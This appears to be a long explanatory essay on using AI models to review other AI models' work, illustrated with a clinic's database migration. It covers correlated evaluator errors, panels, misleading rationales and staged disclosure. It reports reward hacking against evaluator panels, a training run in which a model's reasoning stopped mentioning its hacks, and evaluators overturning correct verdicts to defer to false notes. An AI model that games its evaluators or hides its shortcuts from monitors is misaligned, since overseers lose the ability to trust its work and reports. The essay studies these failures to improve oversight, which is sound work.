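In the main comparison, the first Claude review missed 94 planted errors. GPT-5.4 found 29 of them, while a second Claude review found only eight. The two models' misses were still far from independent. GPT-5.4 found 43% of all the planted errors but only 31% of those Claude missed.

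These results do not show whether the benefit came from using a different model or a better reviewer. GPT-5.4 matched more errors than Claude in the main comparison, so replacing a Claude review with a GPT-5.4 review should help even if both models make the same kinds of mistakes. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces of work for which no review had failed. The mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair matched 76. The gain of 4.1 percentage points was not significant (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3).

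A weak second model may add nothing useful. Given the work and the original request, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower F1 score than a single same-session review by Claude. Given only the work, it scored about the same as Claude's review. The best reviewer also varied with the kind of work. With the same prompt, Claude scored 40.7% on code to GPT-5.4's 29.8%, but 24.5% on tutorials to GPT-5.4's 40.7%.

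Using a different model as the evaluator can also introduce false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 unmatched findings from other companies' models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these cases, the reviewer claimed that a real tool or feature did not exist. The count is approximate because it comes from an automatic keyword search.

The study is small, and its records have several problems. The suspicious same-session run is also excluded here, as are 14 failed calls, but that run is not part of the comparison between fresh reviews. The 56.7% is the highest result among the possible pairings, the lowest of which was 44.7%, while pairs of Claude reviews ranged from 30.0% to 42.7%. Two thirds of the Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English, so the Korean keyword matching may have exaggerated the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

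The design may also understate the benefit of a second model because Claude planted the errors itself, so it presumably had the knowledge to recognize most of them. Errors that remain after a model has tried to write a correct plan are more likely to be ones it cannot recognize. When Song repeated the comparison using another benchmark's data on models' natural errors, the mixed pair's advantage was only 0.5 points and could have been due to chance. However, those data came from much older models and measured whether a reviewer rejected a whole response, so they do not settle the question.

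### What the same model can still catch

A model can catch some of its own mistakes with the same parameters, because reviewing is a different task from proposing. In a software migration, for example, the proposer has to design the whole migration, while the evaluator can spend all its effort checking one conversion step. The evaluator can also run that step, open files that the proposer ignored, or compare several conflicting plans.

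*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds a review system around these advantages. One model first attempts the same task ten times. In a separate conversation, the same model looks for claims on which the drafts disagree and checks them against the source files. In another, it looks for errors and omissions that all ten drafts may share. In a third, it receives both sets of findings, chooses the best draft and revises it. The model never sees the answer key or the grading criteria.

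Suppose two drafts of a financial report give revenue as $100 million and a third gives $120 million. The first check shows that the higher figure comes from the final accounts and the lower one from an earlier version. The second check shows that the accounts are in euros, although all three drafts use dollars.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five benchmarks of long office and programming tasks. The table gives average scores across the five. Every method had the same ten drafts available.

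| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single draft, no review | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Score all drafts at once and choose one | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Compare drafts in pairs and choose one | 49.1 | 51.3 |
| Check drafts with files and tools and choose one | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| VeriHarness, choosing a draft | 51.6 | 53.7 |
| VeriHarness, choosing and revising a draft | 53.4 | 56.1 |

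The full system gained 6.2 points with Gemini and 6.4 with Claude, calculated before rounding. Giving the model access to files and tools did little better than having it compare the drafts in pairs. The extra gain came from telling the model what to check and how, partly through a library of checking procedures written by people. Removing the library lowered the full system's scores by 2.1 points with Gemini and 2.3 with Claude, so the results do not come from the model's own knowledge alone.

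VeriHarness helped much less when the drafts shared a mistake. On tasks from banking, law and consulting, when all ten of Claude's drafts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When the drafts disagreed, at least one was right 74% of the time, but the most common answer was right only 47% of the time. Choosing a draft with VeriHarness gained 6.1 points on tasks where the drafts gave different answers and 0.6 points on tasks where they all gave the same one.

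The supplier's day-first clinics show how disagreement between plans can reveal an error. If the model has an independent 82% chance of misreading the dates on each attempt, all ten plans will be defective at only about 14% of these clinics (0.82¹⁰). At the other 86%, at least one plan will be sound, and its dates will differ from those in the defective plans. The evaluator can then check the dates against the printed diary. If the model misreads the dates every time, all the plans agree and nothing draws attention to the error.

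Searching for shared errors did little harm, since the model never rejected a claim that all ten drafts had right. But the model also left many errors in place. In about 70% of the shared errors it upheld, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error was in a later step.

These experiments measured the quality of the finished work rather than a miss rate, because VeriHarness always delivers something instead of simply rejecting a task. They show that same-model review can help, but not that it is the best choice, because they did not include an evaluator from a different model.

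Zhang and colleagues also let Claude write its own checking procedures after seeing how graders had marked its earlier failures. On new tasks, these procedures raised its score by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another, compared with having none. For both benchmarks, Claude included a warning that a recalculation does not confirm a figure just because it matches the drafts. It wrote this warning only after learning from the graders' marks which of the shared answers were wrong.

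## How many independent opinions a panel of AI evaluators contains

A designer who does not trust any single evaluator can let a panel vote. The clinic's software supplier might show each migration plan to nine models and carry it out only if at least five accept it. The added safety over a single review depends on how often the nine models make the same mistakes.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

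The usual argument for panels comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, which is more than one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group, and its probability of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. For an odd number n of voters:

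P(majority right) = sum, over every m above n/2, of C(n, m) × pᵐ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ

C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose which m of the n voters are right. If each voter is independently right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is right 98.0% of the time.

The theorem multiplies the voters' probabilities together, which is valid only if they are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns that secret voting does not ensure this, because voters who never influence each other may still share evidence, concepts and methods. In Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, the defendant's guilt affects the jurors' votes only through the evidence they all saw, so adding jurors cannot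 correct for misleading evidence. Similarly, nine evaluators that read an inventory without the home visits will probably all find the plan complete.

Grofman, Owen and Feld, in *13 theorems in search of truth*, also state the theorem's reverse case, in which larger groups do worse if p is below one half. The supplier's same-model evaluator catches 98% of defective plans at ordinary clinics but only 18% at day-first clinics. Of the 100 defective plans, 18 are at ordinary clinics and 82 are at day-first clinics, so a single run catches 32. A majority vote among nine separate runs would catch nearly all of the 18 but only about one of the 82, for a total of 19. If any one of the nine runs could veto a plan, they would catch about 83% of the day-first defects but also block more sound plans.

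### The effective number of votes

Even when every voter is usually right, correlated errors reduce what each extra vote adds. As before, score each failure as 1 and each success as 0. Suppose k evaluators' scores all have variance v, and every pair has error correlation r. The variance of their average score is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

variance of the average = (kv + k(k − 1)rv) / k² = v × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

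The average of m fully independent evaluators would have variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The number of independent opinions is k when r is 0 and 1 when r is 1. For any r above 0, it approaches 1/r as the panel grows.

| Error correlation | 3 evaluators | 5 evaluators | 9 evaluators | Ceiling |
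|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.391 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.64 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people in the same household or town tend to give similar answers. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

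### Nine evaluators and 1,000 items

The measured correlation in the middle row of the table comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

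The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the nine models provided 2.18 effective votes. Five of them would have provided 1.96 on average. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli also simulated evaluators that made the same kinds of errors at the same rates, but whose errors were independent given the correct label and the level of human disagreement. Their majority vote was right about 94% of the time.

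All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The models agreed unanimously on 319 items, and on 29 of those (9.1%) they all chose the same wrong label. If the models had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

Choosing one model from each of the seven families did not help and gave only 1.93 effective votes. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.456.

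Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on this and two similar datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels at random from the 100 for each item. The comparison also favors people because their most common label defined the correct answer, so a large majority of them could never be wrong together.

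Other ways of combining the votes barely helped. Giving more weight to the more accurate models, with weights set using the correct labels, raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. Another standard method, which estimates each model's reliability from the votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent voters. A method that also accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but reduced accuracy on another.

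At least one model had the right answer on 94.9% of items, and on about 23% of all items the vote was wrong even though some model was right. Fixed weights for each model don't identify which one to trust on a particular item.

### Ambiguous items and newer models

Sentence pairs like these are an imperfect test, because people often disagree about them. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, nine models that all choose the second label have not clearly made a shared mistake. Of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the most ambiguous third.

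Kohli also tested the panel on less ambiguous items. It had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the evaluator picks the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed in advance. The majority was right on 92.7% of the RewardBench items, compared with a predicted 99.5%. Ambiguity may therefore have widened the 22-point gap on the sentence pairs, but it doesn't explain why nine models were worth about two votes. All of these tasks were short classifications, though, and evaluators that can open files and run tests may share fewer errors.

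Newer models do not seem to be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from a newer version of RewardBench. Each model was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a mean correlation of 0.56, which gives the three models 1.41 effective votes. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The errors of ten weaker evaluators, made from five open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of only 0.21, which gives 3.5 effective votes. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more of their errors.

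### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number of votes describes how much averaging steadies a panel's error rate. It does not determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose three evaluators each fail on 100 of the supplier's 1,000 clinics, and each pair fails together on 40. The error correlation is 0.33 and the panel has 1.8 effective votes, but the failures could still overlap in very different ways:

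| Clinics where all three fail | Clinics where exactly two fail | Majority vote fails on | Panel fails on, if any member can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

With the overlap in the top row, a majority vote does worse than a single evaluator, but giving each member a veto catches every defect. In the bottom row, both rules fail on the same 40 clinics.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the members of a panel of three or more fail together. That rate limits any method that chooses among the members' answers, since no method can choose a right answer that no member gave. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model based on the average correlation predicted 2.1%.

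A panel can look more independent as its majority vote becomes less accurate. Hossain and colleagues reversed the answer key for selected pairs so that a group of evaluators with a strong preference for one position counted as wrong together on them. Reversing 20% of the key lowered the measured correlation from 0.22 to 0.07 and raised the effective number of votes from 3.4 to 6.0, although the majority was wrong more often. Errors concentrated in one part of a panel can lower the average correlation because the rest of the panel is right on those items.

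More effective votes may not bring higher accuracy either. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, which raised the number of effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. This mixed panel's majority vote was correct on 91.5% of pairs, while a panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% with 1.41 effective votes.

### Evaluators built differently

If language models share errors because they work in similar ways, a different kind of evaluator might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's most confident errors. They also repeated 86.5% of Decider's, compared with 47.9% expected by chance. More expensive language models from the same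 vendors repeated 94.8% of Jev's most confident errors, almost the same share as the original models.

This limits how much combining the two kinds of evaluator can improve accuracy. A designer might let a decision model decide the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a language model. The combination is more accurate than the language model alone only if the decision model is confident and right on cases the language model would get wrong. Such cases were rare for Jev. With the cheaper language models, the largest gain over the best single evaluator was 2.7 percentage points, even with the confidence threshold tuned on the test items.

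The experiment shows that changing how an evaluator produces its verdict may leave most of the shared errors in place. It does not show that architecture is irrelevant, because it is uncertain whether either decision model learned from different sources. The Decider is a further-trained version of the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and GPT-5.6 Sol labeled some of its training data. Jev's developer has not disclosed what data Jev was trained on.

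Some of the errors may also be in the human ratings. Where several people had rated an item that Jev confidently got wrong, they had usually disagreed with one another. A different evaluator can also sometimes be right where the language models are wrong. On a set of essays by language learners, the Decider matched the human rating 47% of the time, compared with 14% to 30% for the language models. The paper has no explanation for this result.

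### Plans selected for high scores

These correlations were all measured on items that nobody had selected for their scores, but a proposer can generate many plans and submit the one the panel scores highest. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyzes this case by splitting each evaluator's scoring error into a part shared by the whole panel and a part specific to that evaluator. Averaging the scores shrinks the specific parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. Picking the plan with the highest average therefore favors plans that the whole panel overrates, and the more plans the proposer generates, the larger the overrating can be.

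Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a flaw that leads every evaluator to give it top marks. A test on 200 ordinary plans will probably not include such a plan, so the measured correlation between evaluators will not reflect the flaw. But if the proposer generates 100 plans and submits the highest scorer, there is about a 10% chance that at least one has the flaw, and a flawed plan is then likely to be the one submitted.

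When a proposer learns from earlier scores, Afrin and Shihab's guarantees apply only if the limits on the evaluators' errors still hold given everything the proposer has seen. Measurements on ordinary plans can't show that they do. The panel's own scores can't either, because a plan that every evaluator overrates by ten points gets the same scores as one that is really ten points better. To measure the shared error, the supplier has to check the winning plans against something outside the panel, such as the printed diary.

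A panel can still choose better than a single evaluator. Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Choosing by the panel's average score gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by a single evaluator's score did on average (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8).

### When a panel is worth using

A panel can beat its average member without clearly beating its best one. In Kohli's main test, the average model was right 67.5% of the time and the panel 72.0%, because the vote removed many errors that only a few models made. The panel barely beat the best model, Qwen3-32B, which was right 71.8% of the time. On the other three datasets, the best model beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

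But a designer who wants to use the best model has to know which one it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the nine on another set of sentence pairs and on RewardBench. A designer who chose it for that reason would have got 68.3% on the main test, less than the panel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar argument for large electorates: when nobody knows how competent each voter is, any rule for excluding people may exclude the more competent ones.

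Panels work best when their members are about equally good. Chen formed all 455 trios from 15 models. On a hard benchmark, a trio's majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. Among six models of similar accuracy, a vote by three different models beat a vote among three answers from the best one by an average of 2.7 points.

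A panel with few effective votes can also outperform all its members. *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labeling products in online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as evaluators. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes but was more accurate than any single evaluator. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding another family helped more than adding another prompt.

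The supplier's choice depends on whether it has past plans whose defects it knows. If it does, it can use them to test whether one evaluator beats the vote, and whether a majority or a single veto works better. If it doesn't, using a panel of similarly capable models from different families at least avoids relying on the worst one alone.

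## Blind and informed review of a plan and its rationale

The clinic's software supplier has to choose its evaluators and decide what to show them. A migration plan can come with a rationale, its author's name, earlier reviewers' verdicts and the clinic's original request. Each of these can help or mislead the evaluator.

| Material | What it can contribute | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | States assumptions that the evaluator can check | Makes a defective plan sound reasonable |
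| Author's identity | Points to mistakes this author often makes | Gives the plan credit it has not earned |
| Earlier verdicts | Report defects the evaluator might overlook | Encourage the evaluator to agree instead of checking |
| Original request | Shows what the plan is supposed to achieve | Passes on the requester's own mistakes |

A blind review leaves out the first three, and an informed review includes some or all of them. The author's name may matter least, since it barely changed patch ratings in Khullar and colleagues' experiment. The rationale and earlier verdicts have much larger effects.

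### Better discrimination or a lower bar

Suppose an evaluator approves more plans once it can read the rationales. It may have become better at recognizing sound plans, or more willing to approve plans regardless of quality. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two possibilities.

The theory assumes that each plan looks sound to the evaluator to some degree. This apparent soundness follows one bell curve for defective plans and another, centered higher, for sound ones. The evaluator accepts any plan whose apparent soundness clears a fixed bar and rejects the rest. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, describes where the bar stands, and a lower c means that the evaluator accepts more readily. Both can be calculated from two rejection rates:

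d′ = z(share of defective plans rejected) − z(share of sound plans rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of defective plans rejected) + z(share of sound plans rejected)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The table gives three invented results for the supplier's evaluator.

| Evaluator sees | Defective plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | d′ | c |
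|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| Plan and a rationale that lowers the bar | 50% | 7% | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Plan and a rationale that informs | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |

In the second row, the miss rate rises from 31% to 50%, although the evaluator can tell the plans apart as well as before. The supplier could in principle reverse this increase by demanding a stricter standard. But changing the standard would not turn the first row into the third, because that would require information the evaluator did not have.

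### Plausible explanations

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both quantities for 14 models that accept images. In the main test, GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and other pictures, and got 96 wrong. Each evaluator saw the picture, the question and the answer, and judged whether the answer was right. Cai and colleagues then added different kinds of explanation and kept everything else the same.

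| Explanation shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written along with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Generic filler | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning taken from another question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

The evaluators' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points when they saw a plain justification and by 13.8 when they saw step-by-step reasoning. They also rejected fewer right answers, which is consistent with a lower bar for accepting answers. On average, c fell by 0.39 with plain justifications and 0.45 with reasoning. The average change in d′ was between 0.04 and 0.09 and could have been due to chance.

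The explanations may still have carried some information. With plain justifications, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ ran from −0.16 to 0.26. That is wide compared with the evaluators' average d′ of about 0.6 without explanations, so a moderate gain or loss is still possible. The evidence that the evaluators' bar shifted is much stronger.

The evaluators accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. A supplier that tracked only the share of correct verdicts would hardly notice that its evaluator had begun accepting more defective plans.

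The text has to support the particular answer to have this effect, since generic filler made the evaluators slightly stricter. It does not have to be manipulative. Cai and colleagues tried 41 persuasion techniques, including threats and appeals to authority, and found no correlation between how rhetorical an explanation was and how much it misled the evaluators. Screening rationales for manipulative language would therefore have helped little here.

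Pointing to the evidence did not help evaluators catch wrong answers either. On a separate set of photographs, 12 evaluators rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when the answers came without an explanation and 57.5% when they came with a plain one. When Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the evaluators rejected 50.3%. A migration rationale that quotes a few sample rows might similarly make the evaluator more confident without making the conversion more correct.

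Two of the 14 models rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, but neither is a clear example of an evaluator that benefits from a good explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7% with plain justifications, but its threshold for accepting answers shifted about as much with filler, so the content of the explanations seems to have had little effect. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate rose from 28.1% to 38.5%, and it also rejected fewer right answers, so it got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, part of that improvement also appeared with filler, and Luna became more lenient on the set of photographs.

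Cai and colleagues tested five changes to the prompt on ten models. The two best changes were telling the model to decide conservatively and telling it to answer the question before judging. They raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% and 13% respectively, compared with showing the explanation alone. But the results varied widely. The conservative instruction added 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B and took away one point for InternVL3.5-8B, so a supplier would need to test it on its own evaluator.

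These were short questions about pictures, and the evaluators had no tools to check anything. A migration plan gives an evaluator more to check, but its rationale can also be longer and more detailed.

### Stronger and weaker evaluators

A rationale might serve as evidence for a capable evaluator but merely persuade a weak evaluator. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this idea by having ten models judge answers with and without the long reasoning that had produced them. The table is based on 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% correctly.

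| Evaluator | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers rejected, answer only | Right answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

Qwen3-8B and most of the other weaker models accepted far more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning. But the miss rates of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell sharply. Tu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that strong models can use reasoning to find errors.

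Signal detection analysis suggests that both models became stricter when they saw the reasoning, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude also went from rejecting 9% of right answers to rejecting 44%, and its d′, which measures that ability, fell from about 1.9 to 1.6. DeepSeek's d′ did not rise either. Being stricter made their verdicts more accurate overall because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. The supplier may want a stricter evaluator, but it could get one without showing the evaluator any rationale.

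When most answers are correct, an evaluator can become more accurate by accepting more of them, even if it catches fewer errors. On a set of school mathematics problems, 94% of the answers were correct. Seeing the reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B's verdicts from 75.2% to 94.6%, because the model then accepted nearly every answer. It accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning.

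Even strong evaluators can be persuaded by a proposer's reasoning. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every evaluator accepted more answers after reading the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks convincing even when the answer is wrong. If so, a more capable proposer needs a more capable evaluator, or one that does not read the proposer's rationale.

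Evaluators also respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads. In another test, Tu and colleagues put four true but irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, although the answers had not changed. When the statements came at the end, the rate fell only to 39.2%.

### A note about an earlier verdict

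*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evaluators that can inspect finished work trust their own findings over somebody else's opinion. Four models judged whether AI agents had completed tasks such as moving files, updating databases and fixing software. The models could read the agent's full record and use tools to check its work. The correct verdicts came from separate checks.

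Each evaluator first judged an item three times, and Brown and colleagues took the majority verdict. The evaluator then judged the item three more times with a sentence added to its instructions saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite verdict.

One task was a database migration. Without the note, the evaluator confirmed that all 200 customer records had moved correctly and passed the work. With the note, it ran much the same checks and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success. It then failed the work, saying it deferred to the expert.

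Across the five sets of tasks, the false note overturned an average of 40% of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts and 17% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The highest rate was 77%, for Qwen3-235B on database tasks, though this was based on only 47 verdicts, of which 36 were overturned. Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned an average of 11% of correct verdicts.

Brown and colleagues had three models classify the reversals by majority vote. In 75% of Opus's reversals and 67% of Sonnet's, the evaluator had reached the right conclusion and then overruled itself. Opus 4.7 was itself one of the three classifiers, so the exact shares are uncertain. The other two evaluators more often stopped checking early or made up a reason to agree with the note. The Claude models' reversals were somewhat more common in longer investigations, possibly because harder items take longer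 to investigate.

For the Claude models, then, this is mostly a failure of disposition, which better tools would not fix.

On four of the five task sets, a false note of failure did more damage than a false note of success. But the note of success is more dangerous for an evaluator whose job is to stop bad plans, because it led evaluators to pass 5% to 36% of the failed work they had correctly rejected, depending on the task set.

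Some deference is reasonable, since these evaluators were right only 70% to 76% of the time without a note, and a real expert might well know better. With a note, Sonnet changed 78 right verdicts to wrong and 81 wrong ones to right, so its accuracy barely changed. Opus changed 287 to wrong and 150 to right, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 62.3%. The two models had similar accuracy without notes, so testing them only that way would not have revealed this difference.

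Telling Sonnet not to defer to earlier reviews reduced its harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but also reduced its helpful ones from 30% to 12%. Rewording the note may work better. In a separate test, Sonnet marked which kinds of error a failed piece of work contained. When a note asserted that particular errors were present, Sonnet then marked 46% to 65% of the kinds of error it had previously left unmarked. When the note only asked it to check for them, it marked 22% to 24%. The supplier could therefore pass on an earlier reviewer's concern as a question ("Are the dates day first?") without the verdict.

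Sharing verdicts also weakens a panel. If the second evaluator reads the first one's verdict before giving its own, the two verdicts are no longer independent, even if the evaluators' models have nothing in common.

### What a blind review misses

Some defects are easier to see in the reasoning than in the plan. The clinic's plan may contain only the instruction "convert the dates to the new format", which is correct but incomplete. The rationale might include the claim that the old database writes the month first because it came from an American company. An evaluator who has the printed diary can check this claim and find that it is false. Likewise, a plan that ends by deleting the old database looks reckless or sensible depending on whether Friday's backup exists, and the backup may appear only in the rationale.

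An example from Tu and colleagues shows how reasoning can reveal a mistake. Qwen3-8B gave the wrong name when asked who the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns" was. The name alone offers few clues that it is wrong, but the model also placed the song on the wrong album in its reasoning. An evaluator that knows the band's albums would have a reason to distrust the rest of the response, but the reasoning would seem coherent to one that doesn't.

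The original request is harder for an evaluator to do without. If the clinic asked to keep records of cancelled appointments because an insurer audits them, a plan that drops them is defective, however well it handles everything else. An evaluator that has not read the request might even praise the plan for cleaning up the data. In Song's experiment, a fresh reviewer found fewer planted errors when it also received the original request, but planted errors are a poor test of whether a reviewer can tell if work serves its purpose. The supplier should normally include the request, and check it for mistakes separately.

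A blind evaluator also cannot apply Drexler's rule that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. The rule gives the proposer a reason to state its assumptions, and that reason is weaker if nobody reads them.

### When a rationale stops informing

Informed review depends on the rationale containing the considerations that shaped the plan, and training can make that less likely. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

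Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that, over the course of training, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

An evaluator that relied on the reasoning to find these shortcuts would have missed at least those shares. It would also have seen admissions decline, and could easily have mistaken the decline for better behavior. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline, although the evidence comes from one pair of small runs.

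The supplier could create the same pressure without meaning to. Suppose it trains the proposer on the evaluator's verdicts, and the evaluator rejects plans when the proposer admits in the rationale that it skipped a trial run. The proposer can earn more approvals by doing the trial run or by no longer mentioning that it skipped one. To avoid rewarding the second option, the supplier can train only on verdicts from a blind evaluator and use the rationales for monitoring. The blind evaluator then has to detect the missing trial run from the plan or the system's records.

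Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro does better than any current model on a benchmark of this ability that did not exist when Google released the model. A rationale from a model with strong control over its reasoning may be accurate, but its apparent candor is weaker evidence of its accuracy.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

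Forensic scientists have faced the same choice between hiding useful information and letting it distort a judgment. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A database search produced a list of similar prints, including one from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner identified the print from the bag as Mayfield's, and two colleagues agreed.

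In April, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison had been negative. The FBI stood by its identification and arrested Mayfield in May. A fingerprint expert appointed by the court also concluded that the print was his. On the same day, the Spanish police announced that they had matched the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian.

The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006 and found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. After noticing real similarities, the examiners began to see further details in the blurred print from Madrid because those details were clear in Mayfield's print. The colleagues who checked the identification knew what the first examiner had concluded, so the four experts who agreed had not given independent opinions.

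Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron used the case in an experiment in 2006. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. One examiner again called the prints a match, three called them a definite mismatch, and one could not decide. Five examiners are too few to estimate how common such reversals are, but in this experiment false information about an earlier verdict changed what experts concluded from the same evidence.

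In 2008, Dan Krane and colleagues proposed sequential unmasking as a remedy for DNA analysis. The analyst interprets the crime scene sample and records the result before seeing the suspect's profile. The analyst then receives other information in stages, only when it is needed. Dror and colleagues later extended the idea to other kinds of forensic comparison. Their version lets examiners revise an earlier judgment after seeing more, but requires them to document the change. Examiners still get useful information eventually, and the record shows how each new piece affected their judgment.

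### Staged disclosure for a migration plan

The supplier can review a migration plan in the same way. In the first stage, the evaluator receives the plan, the clinic's request and access to both databases. It records its verdict, its confidence and the facts each step depends on. For example, it might write that the conversion step is acceptable if the old dates have the month first.

In the second stage, the evaluator also receives the rationale, which shows that the proposer inferred the date format from the database company's nationality. The evaluator checks that inference against the printed diary, finds an appointment on 25/04, and changes its verdict to a rejection. The log records both verdicts and the diary entry that justified the change.

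The evaluator sees earlier verdicts and the author's name last, if at all. By then it has recorded its own findings, so a reversal not based on a new fact is easy to spot. The supplier could require a newly checked fact, such as a diary entry, before any verdict changes in either direction. That rule would have blocked the kind of reversal Brown and colleagues saw most often in the Claude models, where the evaluator deferred to the note without learning anything new.

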